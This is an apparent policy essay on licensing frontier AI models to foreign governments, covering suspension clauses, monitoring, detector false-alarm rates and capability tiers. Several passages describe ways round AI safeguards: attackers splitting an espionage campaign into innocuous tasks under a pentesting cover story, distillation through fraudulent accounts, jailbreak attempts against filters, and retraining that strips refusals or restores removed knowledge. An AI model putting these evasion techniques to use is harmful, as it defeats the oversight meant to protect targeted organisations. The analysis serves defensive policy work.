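The February order came out of a dispute about two forbidden uses, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two.

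Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do with Americans' data. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that they would never hold "any veto power" over it. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would exclude it from military work or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model without restrictions.

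On 27 February, shortly before the deadline, Trump issued his order, and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government did this over written limits that the court found Anthropic could not enforce technically. The court also found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

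The courts have split over the designation, which Hegseth based on two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, DC upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority decided that this law did not require hostile intent. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms.

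HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (13 November 2026) reports that Anthropic has challenged the appeals ruling. For now, the California injunction blocks the broader measures, but the Pentagon can still keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts.

The appeals court's reasoning could worry any supplier that builds limits into a model. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought Claude's training alone could constrain military operations, even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. A foreign defence ministry could say the same about an American model, and would also worry that the US government might use the supplier against it.

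### What a foreign state would accept

In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Tsiporah Fried, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the general case against a supplier's veto. Fried argues that terms such as "weapon" and "human in the loop" are too vague for a company to interpret alone. Suppliers may also have different rules, so an operation could comply with one contract and break another. A company that can stop the service during a crisis also has power over decisions that belong to elected leaders.

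These objections are persuasive for a military operation, where a wrong suspension could get people killed within minutes. They are weaker for a pension office, which can use an older system until the dispute is settled. A neutral panel could also address the worry about interpretation, but it would be too slow for a battlefield. A provider and a foreign state will therefore agree much more easily on civil uses, and a provider that insists on its limits may have to give up military customers, as Anthropic did at home.

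The Gulf deals show that a state can accept intrusive terms when it badly wants the technology. G42 removed Chinese equipment that one of its representatives valued at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although some of it had already lost much of its value. It is also testing a system, which a US official called a voluntary framework, that would let American partners see in real time who uses American chips in the UAE. Emirati officials complained most about changing American rules, and one told the CSIS researchers, "As a partner we need stability".

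Not every state is likely to go this far. The UAE was seeking an enormous supply of chips, and G42 made most of the promises as a company. A ministry in India or Brazil that wants an assistant for office work has cheaper alternatives and less reason to let foreign auditors in. Such a government would probably accept a list of agencies, a ban on acts that its own law already forbids, and audits by a firm that both sides choose. It would probably reject a right for the provider to read classified prompts, to change the forbidden uses during the contract, or to decide alone whether a breach has occurred. HSF Kramer reports that the American government has itself proposed contract terms that would allow all lawful government purposes. Other governments can therefore reasonably ask why they should accept less.

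### A specimen suspension clause

The following clause is meant to address both sides' main concerns. Annex A lists the forbidden acts, Annex B the approved agencies and Annex C the essential services.

1. The provider may suspend an agency if it has evidence that the agency committed an act in Annex A, gave access to a body outside Annex B or refused an audit.
2. The provider sends the agency its evidence 15 working days before the suspension. In the meantime it may block the disputed type of request. It may suspend the agency immediately only if waiting would probably lead to deaths, serious injuries or a major attack on a computer network.
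3. A suspension covers only the accounts that the evidence concerns. Services in Annex C continue unless the suspected misuse comes from them.
4. If the agency denies the misuse, a panel that both sides chose when they signed the license decides within 30 days. The provider has to show that misuse is more likely than not. The agency may show secret records to the panel alone, but if it withholds them, the panel may count this against it.
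5. If the provider loses, it restores access within a day and refunds twice the fees for the period. If it wins, the agency stays suspended until it passes an audit.
6. If the home government orders a suspension, the provider obeys, applies the order as narrowly as the law allows and informs the borrower as soon as it legally can. It then pays for up to six months of the borrower's move to another system.

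Suppose the provider's staff find that someone used an account at a health ministry to submit 40,000 private messages over two nights. In each request, the user told the model to rank the writers by their hostility to the government, which Annex A forbids. The ministry denies responsibility and says an intruder stole an employee's password.

Nobody is in immediate danger, so the provider has to give notice. It blocks further ranking requests the same day, because otherwise the user could finish the ranking during the 15-day notice period. The hospitals continue to summarise patient records through their own accounts. The provider's logs show that the requests came from inside the ministry's network, which is consistent with both explanations, so the panel asks for the ministry's security records.

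If the ministry's records show a break-in, the panel finds no misuse by the agency. The provider then restores the account and pays the refund, which seems harsh on the provider when the ministry's poor security caused the problem. A better version would waive the refund and require the ministry to fix its security before the provider restores the account. If the ministry withholds the records, the panel can rule against it without having to prove who typed the requests. The ministry might instead forge evidence of a break-in, and a panel with no access to the ministry's computers could easily believe it.

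The provider would probably resist the sixth paragraph most, because it would have to pay for a decision it didn't make and couldn't refuse. It might agree to pay up to a fixed maximum, or raise its price to cover the risk. The payment would cover some of what an order from Washington cost the borrower, but the borrower would still lose the model.

Even if the panel decides correctly, whoever submitted the messages still has the rankings from those two nights. The clause can prevent another list if the staff who found the first one could see the requests.

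## Checking who uses a remotely hosted model and for what

The provider in the last example could find the 40,000 messages because the model ran on its own servers and its staff could read the requests. No other form of supply shows a provider as much about how a government uses a model. But the provider directly sees only text, account names and network addresses, and has to work out from these whether a police officer typed a request, and why.

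### One request, step by step

Suppose a clerk at the health ministry uses the licensed model through an account that somebody opened earlier. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists what the company may ask for, including an organisation's legal name, address and registration number, and a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie from the person acting for it. These checks give good evidence that the organisation exists and that the person is who they claim to be. They don't show that the ministry authorised that person, so the provider should confirm the account with the officials who negotiated the licence.

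A ministry clerk's software identifies itself to the server with a credential, usually a password or an API key (a long secret string that identifies the account). The server treats any request with a valid key as the ministry's, so anyone who copies the key can use the model too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an attacker who used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider can require each employee to sign in with a physical device, which is harder to steal, but a clerk who has signed in can still type a question for a friend in the police.

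Every request also comes from an IP address, which has to work because the provider's servers send the answer there, but it may belong to a relay in another country. Most of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts in a network that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese developer Moonshot appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. A provider can be stricter with a ministry by accepting requests only from the ministry's own network. Outsiders then have to break into that network or have the ministry let them in.

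Next, classifiers score the request and the answer for signs of forbidden use. A classifier can detect that a text ranks named people or contains attack code, but it can't reliably identify the purpose. One user in Anthropic's report, who was buying equipment for Russian government and defence customers, made ordinary-looking requests for help with price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. A request to list patients with gunshot wounds is just as ambiguous, since a surgeon and a police officer could both use the list.

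The provider may also keep a log. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company's abuse-monitoring logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier results, and OpenAI normally keeps them for up to 30 days. A complete log is strong evidence of what the ministry's account sent and received, but it doesn't show whether the clerk then filed the summaries or forwarded them to the interior ministry.

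If a classifier flags a request, an investigator can read the surrounding requests together and compare them with activity on other accounts. This can establish a pattern, but the investigator can usually say only who is probably behind it. For example, Anthropic describes one user as "likely affiliated with the PLA", the Chinese military.

Finally, the provider can suspend the account. It can verify immediately that the account no longer works, but not that the user has stopped using the model. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. A suspended ministry could also buy access through a reseller, though it would lose the support and legal protection that came with its licence.

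### Nationality, location, employer and ownership

A Malaysian citizen might work in Dubai for a hospital contractor with a Chinese parent company. The provider could have rules about citizenship and location, a list of licensed agencies and a ban on Chinese-owned firms. Each rule depends on a different fact about this person, so the provider needs different evidence for each.

| Fact | Best evidence | Main weakness |
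|---|---|---|
| Nationality | A passport | Some people have two; a driving licence usually doesn't show any |
| Location | The IP address, or a connection from an approved office | A relay can hide where the user really is |
| Employer | The employer's own sign-in system | The employer decides who is on the staff list |
| Ownership | Company registers and shareholder records | Shell companies can hide the owner |

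In June 2026 Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality. Checking every user's ID would have solved only part of the problem, because the company accepts driving licences, which don't establish nationality, and passports would have marked permanent residents as foreign even though the export order exempted them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need their own controls for users' nationality.

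Nationality is of little use for supervising a foreign ministry, because nearly all its staff are foreigners to the provider. It could matter for administrators and contractors with ties to a rival state, but American arms-export rules contain a better test for them. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that those rules permit certain transfers if staff have a security clearance from the host government, or if their organisation screens them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel and continuing business ties. The article recommends this approach for foreign employees of American AI companies. A ministry could use it too, but the provider would then be relying on the foreign government to vet its own people.

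The most important thing to check is each user's employer, because the licence lists the agencies that may use the model. A ministry's sign-in system can confirm that a user is on its staff and can block people on the day they leave. But it would also admit a police officer whom the ministry had added to its staff list. The system is therefore a good way for the provider to keep outsiders out, but a poor check on a ministry that chooses to let them in.

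Checking ownership matters mainly for contractors. Anthropic claims that the Chinese developer MiniMax resold access to American models through a shell company with no obvious link to itself. A provider that checked only the shell company's name would have missed the connection.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the licensed agencies together send 1,000,000 requests a month, and 0.1 percent of these breach the licence. A detector catches 95 percent of the breaches and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other requests. These rates are invented, but they would be respectable for a detector that classifies text by its purpose.

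1,000 breaches × 0.95 = 950 true alarms

999,000 permitted requests × 0.01 = 9,990 false alarms

950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 0.087

Only about 9 percent of the alarms are real, and the detector misses 50 breaches. Permitted requests outnumber breaches by 999 to one, so even a small error rate on permitted requests produces far more false alarms than real ones. The share of real alarms is even lower for rarer offences. If only 10 requests in a million were serious attempts to break into a foreign network, the same detector would raise about a thousand false alarms for every real one.

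A provider that suspended an agency after a single alarm would be acting on a false alarm about ten times out of eleven. It would also eventually suspend every agency, because an honest agency that sends 10,000 requests should expect about 100 false alarms.

The rate of alarms is much more informative. If a tenth of another agency's 10,000 requests breached the licence, the detector would raise about 1,040 alarms, ten times as many as for the honest agency. The provider could see this difference without reading any of the requests. It would still have to allow for the kind of work each agency does, since a cyber defence unit that routinely handles attack code will set off more alarms than a school inspectorate.

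Running a second detector on only the flagged requests would also reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 90 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, the mistakes would probably be related. For example, both detectors might wrongly flag a doctor's notes on gunshot wounds for the same reason.

People therefore have to review many of the alarms. At five minutes each, 10,940 alarms would take about 912 hours a month, the work of nearly six full-time reviewers. They would spend most of their time reading legitimate requests from a foreign government.

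Even confirmed misuse of an account may not justify suspending a state's access, because the user may have been an employee acting alone or an intruder with a stolen password. A provider should cut off a whole government only if it has evidence that senior officials ordered the misuse or refused to stop it. That evidence is more likely to come from how the government responds to a complaint than from the logs. A single alarm is enough to justify withholding one answer or starting a review.

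### What logs have revealed

Providers have nevertheless found large operations in their logs. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The best-documented case is a campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese state-sponsored.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from searching a network to attacking it.

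The operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic eventually noticed because the activity went on for so long. The company then mapped the operation over ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities.

Anthropic reconstructed the operation in detail from the logs, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. The operators' cover story should also worry a provider that licenses a model for cyber defence. GTG-1002 had to pretend to be a security team, but a licensed cyber agency would be one, and many of its legitimate requests would look like the early stages of an attack. The licence could require the agency to list the networks it has permission to test, and the provider could check the targets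 in its requests against that list, which is easier than guessing at motives.

Anthropic has also used logs to detect rival developers distilling Claude. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported that in June Anthropic also accused Alibaba of collecting more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to over 151 million for May to July, which partly overlaps with the earlier period.

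| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

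All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and campaigns for export controls on China. Outsiders can't check the logs, although Anthropic says industry partners confirmed some of the findings on their own platforms.

Individual prompts were often harmless. Anthropic found the campaigns because thousands of similar prompts arrived through many accounts, sometimes with synchronised timing and shared payment methods. It then used IP addresses and request metadata to attribute the campaigns to particular companies.

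Distillation on this scale should be easier to stop when it runs through a ministry's account, because the provider can agree a monthly limit on requests and enforce it without reading them. A smaller operation could still go unnoticed. Anthropic's research found that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and 50,000 training prompts would add only 5 percent to the monthly total of a government that sends a million requests.

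### Monitoring a state means reading its work

An investigator who checks a government's requests for forbidden uses can also read the permitted requests. A finance ministry might ask the model what would happen if it devalued the currency next month, and a trade ministry might ask how far it could give way in talks with Washington. Even without the text of the requests, a sudden rise in night-time use at a defence ministry could be a useful warning to another country. A licensee government therefore has good reason to see monitoring as possible espionage, even if the provider intends only to enforce the licence.

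According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic could therefore see footage of one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu, working passwords for a Russian government database, and the design of a Chinese police system for comparing people's movements with police records. These customers had no licence from Anthropic and apparently didn't know that their requests were going to an American company. A government that uses a Chinese model remotely faces the same uncertainty about who else is reading its prompts.

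Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It writes that AI providers will gain insight into threats "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack", and that researchers sometimes reveal secrets by accident. The company shares intelligence with authorities where it considers this appropriate. If it shared intelligence from a licensed ministry's prompts, the home government could learn the ministry's secrets without issuing an order.

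Identity checks also create records. An outside company, Persona, holds the ID images and selfies from Anthropic's checks, and Anthropic says it will disclose identity data when valid legal process requires it. A health ministry may accept this, but an intelligence service wouldn't hand over its officers' IDs and photos.

However, less monitoring helps people who want to hide what they are doing. The platform that served virologists used a service with zero data retention, so the provider didn't keep prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic's investigation began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a virus more transmissible. Some of the platform's users kept using Claude through zero-retention partners after the bans.

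When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days' data retention, saying this was necessary for investigating ways around its safeguards. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the rule overrode agreements in which customers had negotiated zero retention. The rule also applied on other companies' clouds. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months later, after businesses complained. A government with state secrets to protect will probably push at least as hard as those businesses, and should try to fix the retention terms for the full length of its licence.

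### Ways to monitor without reading everything

The ministry borrowing the model could store the full record of its requests, while the provider kept only a hash of each one, which is a short code calculated from the text. If the ministry later changed a record, its hash would no longer match the provider's copy. In a dispute, the ministry could open only the relevant records to the provider. But this arrangement preserves evidence without detecting misuse, so unless an automated system screened the requests first, nobody outside the ministry would know that there was something to investigate. The ministry could also refuse to open its records.

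OpenAI has developed a product that combines customer-held data with automated screening. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or answers. The data stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* sets out plans for a gradual launch and a technical paper for September 2026. OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

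This could suit a ministry with confidential but not highly secret work. The ministry would still have to trust that the signal contains no more than OpenAI claims, and that the servers keep no copy of the prompts while the model processes them, unless special hardware can prove what software is running. If about nine in ten alarms are false and the provider's staff can't read the requests behind them, the provider can't tell which alarms to act on. It can ask the ministry to explain, but a ministry that is misusing the model will have prepared an explanation.

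Aggregate reports reveal less. Each month, the provider could receive a count of each agency's alarms and of its requests by type of task. It would notice if a health ministry's alarm rate rose from 1 percent to 10 percent, or if the ministry suddenly began ranking thousands of people. It would almost certainly miss fifty improper requests among a million. The provider should therefore use the reports to decide when to start an audit, without treating a normal month as proof of good behaviour.

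Third-party reviewers acceptable to both governments could instead read a random sample of alarms on the ministry's premises and tell the provider only how many were breaches. In the example with 10,940 alarms, a sample of 200 should contain about 17 breaches. That would be enough to estimate the scale of misuse, and the reviewers would read only a tiny part of the ministry's work. They would need the provider's hashes to check that the ministry hadn't altered or removed any records. They would also be too slow to stop an attack in progress, so the provider would need the right to block specific requests in the meantime.

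No ready-made standard exists for such reviewers. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that developers and governments haven't agreed on what counts as adequate access even for the independent experts who test models for safety. It also raises the questions of who sets the criteria for access and what recourse an excluded user has. The two sides would have to settle these questions in the licence. They could start with a modest safeguard that already exists in part. According to Forrester, Anthropic says it logs each time a person views the retained data. A borrower could ask for a copy of that log, and for a third party to check it.

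The right combination depends on the agency. A health ministry could probably let the provider keep full logs for 30 days if it removed patients' names first. A finance or foreign ministry would have reason to insist on holding its own logs, with automated screening, monthly totals and outside reviewers. An intelligence service is unlikely to accept any monitoring that would satisfy a careful provider, because even the subjects of its questions are secret. The provider then has to refuse or supply a model it is willing to leave unmonitored.

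## Supplying a version with fewer abilities

A provider that can't watch how a government uses a model can still limit what the model will do. A capability tier is a version or setting of a model that gives a class of users more or fewer abilities. A health ministry could get a tier that summarises patient records but won't write code for cyberattacks, while a cyber defence agency could get one that does both. American companies already sell tiers like these, mainly to give vetted security teams abilities that other users don't get.

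### Fable, Mythos and Astra

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same price, and they differ only in their safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a sign of distillation, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic has lifted the cybersecurity safeguard for Mythos users, so Mythos answers those requests directly. Anthropic also planned a tier for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

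More than 95 percent of Fable sessions in Anthropic's early data involved no handover to the older model, Opus 4.8. But that share probably varies widely between customers. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, so a health ministry might run into the limit many times a day, while a finance ministry might never notice it.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this is the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber ability, which means it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without a person guiding each step. Ordinary customers get Astra with limits on advanced security work, and accounts OpenAI considers higher risk get a setting that refuses more kinds of request. Full access went first to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026)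 reports that the group includes the US government, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations in it.

Other security teams apply through Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. Its Blue tier covers defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Its Red tier covers authorised attempts to break into systems and research into new flaws. Under rules OpenAI published in November 2026, an organisation needs Red approval to reduce Astra's standard limits. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires a further approval.

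### Who decides on admission

Formally, the provider decides who gets access. Anthropic picked the partners in Project Glasswing. OpenAI reviews each Daybreak application, considering the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. Governments have their own application form, and no purchase or contract guarantees admission. OpenAI says Red is available only to approved businesses and enterprises, so it's unclear whether a ministry could get it.

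The White House gained considerable influence over who could use Mythos during 2026. In April it rejected Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organisations that already had the model, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Officials feared that more users would leave too little computing power for the government. A foreign ministry that wants Mythos therefore competes with American agencies for computing power, even if nobody distrusts the ministry.

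In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate who could use the newest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists now need government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House calls participation voluntary.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the companies have no real choice. The centre, an advocacy group critical of Trump, points to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first gave to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release about two weeks later. Yet Trump's executive order of 2 June says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The GPT-5.6 case and the April refusal show that officials can delay a release or keep a partner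 list short. The stronger claim that they approve every partner rests on CNBC's anonymous sources.

The US government has not published its framework for reviewing models. According to Fortune (2026), the director of the National Security Agency determines which models it covers, and the tests behind that decision may be classified. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes American companies seeking "trusted partner" status without knowing how to get it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A borrower should therefore ask the provider for written confirmation that Washington has no objection, though Washington could still object later.

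### Five ways to limit a model

Providers have five main ways to create a weaker tier. They differ most in what happens when the borrower holds the weights.

| Method | Cost in usefulness | If the borrower holds the weights | If the borrower can also retrain the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Harmless requests near the forbidden subject fail | The borrower can leave the filter out | No protection |
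| Training the model to refuse | The model refuses some legitimate work | The refusals remain, but jailbreaks can get around them | A modest amount of training removes them |
| Abilities unlocked by credential | Small for approved users | The borrower no longer needs the credential | No protection |
| Removing knowledge after training | May weaken related subjects | The limit remains | A little training brings most of the knowledge back |
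| Leaving data out of training | Weakens related subjects; each version needs its own training run | The limit remains | The borrower needs far more data and computing power to undo it |

**Filters**, such as Fable's classifiers, work outside the model. With its filters on, Fable made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests, but nobody in those tests tried to evade the filters. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, and found none. However, Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial, and Amazon's researchers soon found a narrower jailbreak. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* describes Fable's safeguards as an overlay that Anthropic applies when the model runs, separate from the weights. A government that received Fable's weights would therefore also have Mythos.

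**Refusal training** changes the weights so that the model itself declines. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, against 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But a determined user can try repeatedly. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI runs classifiers that can catch what the model lets through. A government with the weights wouldn't face those classifiers, and it could train the refusals away. OpenAI itself made GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol and trained it to refuse fewer risky requests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*.

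With **credentials**, the model keeps the ability, but only approved accounts can use it. In Daybreak, an administrator turns on the extra access for particular staff or projects, and the user must then enable it for the request. GPT-6 Cyber also accepts programmed requests only from approved internet addresses. This suits a government with very different agencies, because the cyber defence unit can have abilities that the pension office doesn't. However, the provider's servers enforce these restrictions, so they don't apply once the weights are somewhere else.

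**Removing knowledge after training**, or unlearning, means training the finished model to do badly on a chosen subject. One technique, MaxEnt, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about what comes next in text on that subject. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found that a little further training mostly reversed the effect, so the knowledge was evidently still in the weights.

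**Leaving data out** of training prevents the model from learning the subject. It is the most durable of the five methods, but a provider that wanted five versions with different gaps would have to train five frontier models, which is prohibitively expensive. A user can also paste a virology textbook into the prompt, and a capable model may be able to reason from it even if its training data contained none.

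A provider that offers remote access can easily combine filters, refusals and credentials, and adjust them every week. If it hands over the weights, it can restrict the borrower only by leaving abilities out of the model's training, and that works only until the borrower trains the model to have them.

### Experiments on removing dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the best-known test of leaving data out. Researchers removed biology texts with both peaceful and harmful uses from a model's training data, and its general abilities did not suffer. The model still did badly on questions that stood in for bioweapons knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens, the units of text that models process.

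That would stop most individuals, but it is a small effort for a state. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so 300 million tokens on a model with 100 billion parameters would take

6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> = 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations

Sixty-four H100 chips running at 40 percent of their theoretical 16-bit speed could do this training in about two hours. The filtered model withstood that much training, so a government would need to do more, but ten times as much would still take less than a day. Finding suitable text and people who can judge the results would probably be harder than finding the chips.

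Roland and colleagues tried to get the benefits of filtering without training a separate model for each tier. Their method, GRAM, adds a small removable module to the network for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the rest of the network. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the module, which the provider can switch off for some customers or delete before handing over the weights.

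Researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The resulting model closely matched separate models trained on filtered data, at a fifth of the training cost. A provider can turn the module for each subject on or off independently, so one training run yields 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 tiers.

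GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. They measured leftover knowledge by finding how far through its training an ordinary model predicted the forbidden text equally well. The GRAM model matched an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training, and the filtered model matched one 85 percent of the way through. Filtering did worse because it lets unlabelled virology papers into the general data. GRAM's advantage is practical, since no developer can label a frontier model's training data perfectly, but the GRAM model still kept considerable knowledge of the forbidden text.

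GRAM removed knowledge more effectively as the researchers increased the model's size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But Kimi K3 is 560 times larger than their largest model. They tested whether the knowledge came back by retraining the models on only about half a million tokens, and they expect a larger retraining effort to recover some of it. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

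Other recent work supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related technique that concentrated biology knowledge from Wikipedia in removable parts of a model. It gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing that knowledge and keeping the rest, and retraining did not easily restore what was removed, but it used more computing power. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also periodically trained the model to predict such text badly. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Medicine was only a test subject, but it shows a drawback of this approach, because a health ministry would have no use for the resulting model.

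Some developers already filter the training data for models they release openly. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2, a biology model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers then trained Evo 2 on such genomes and improved some of the abilities the omission was meant to prevent.

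### Can a model find flaws only for defenders?

All these methods assume that a provider can tell the dangerous ability from the useful one. That may be fairly easy when the customer is a tax office and the dangerous ability is virology. It is much harder in cybersecurity, where, as the Brennan Center notes, hospitals and attackers can both use the same search for security flaws.

Suppose a cyber defence agency asks a model to examine the program that runs its firewall. The model reads the code, finds a flaw and explains how someone could use it to get in. An attacker needs the same information. Their tasks differ only afterwards, when the defender writes a patch and the attacker writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Defenders often write exploits too, to prove that a flaw is real and that their patch works.

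Removing cybersecurity texts from training might not help much either, since a model that understands code well can probably find mistakes in it. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, while the core of the model learned general programming. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted such papers, which doesn't show whether it could still find a flaw in a firewall. They acknowledge that there may be no way to cleanly separate a harmful ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

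Providers therefore restrict abilities by task and by user. Daybreak Blue covers many tasks that mostly help defenders, and Red is for organisations that OpenAI trusts with the rest. This hinders defenders outside the trusted group. Many of them have met high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and OpenAI accepts that Astra's safeguards will sometimes stop legitimate security work.

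OpenAI also allows Daybreak users to test only systems that they own or have permission to test. This rule makes sense for a company but works less well for a state. If the agency's firewall is a common commercial product, a flaw in its own copy is also in the copy of every foreign ministry that uses it. The agency could follow the rule and still collect ways to break into other countries' networks.

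A licence could require the agency to report each flaw the model finds to the software's maker within, say, two weeks. Under remote access, a provider that could read the model's findings could check this and also report flaws itself. Once users had installed the patch, the flaw would lose most of its value for spying. A government that wanted the model only for defence would lose little by agreeing, though it might ask for more time to protect its own systems first.

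### Export-grade models

Some analysts expect tiers to become a tool of foreign policy. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different countries will receive different versions of the same American models, with broad access below the frontier and selective access to the most capable versions. Arms exports are a rough precedent, since the United States has sometimes kept its most advanced equipment and sold allies more controlled versions. But a provider can weaken a hosted model at any time, while a fighter aircraft stays largely the same after delivery.

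An export version is better than a ban for most civil users. The June order also cut off people who only wanted help with spreadsheets. A ministry that drafts letters and summarises reports loses almost nothing if its model can't write exploits, and the provider keeps a customer.

However, the government can weaken this protection by combining models. It can use the licensed model to plan and manage a large software project, then give the forbidden steps to an open-weight model that it runs itself. The reduced version therefore withholds only the frontier model's advantage over open-weight models at those steps, though that advantage may be large for advanced hacking.

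Licensees may also resent getting a less capable version, as close allies already do. HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* quotes Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complaining that Washington should not have withheld Mythos from intelligence partners such as Australia and Britain. Chicago Policy Review proposes that Washington tell allies what determines their tier, when it can restrict their access and how it will protect them from sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would accept common security standards and limits on passing the technology on. Governments without a treaty would have even more reason to ask for these assurances, but less influence over Washington's response.

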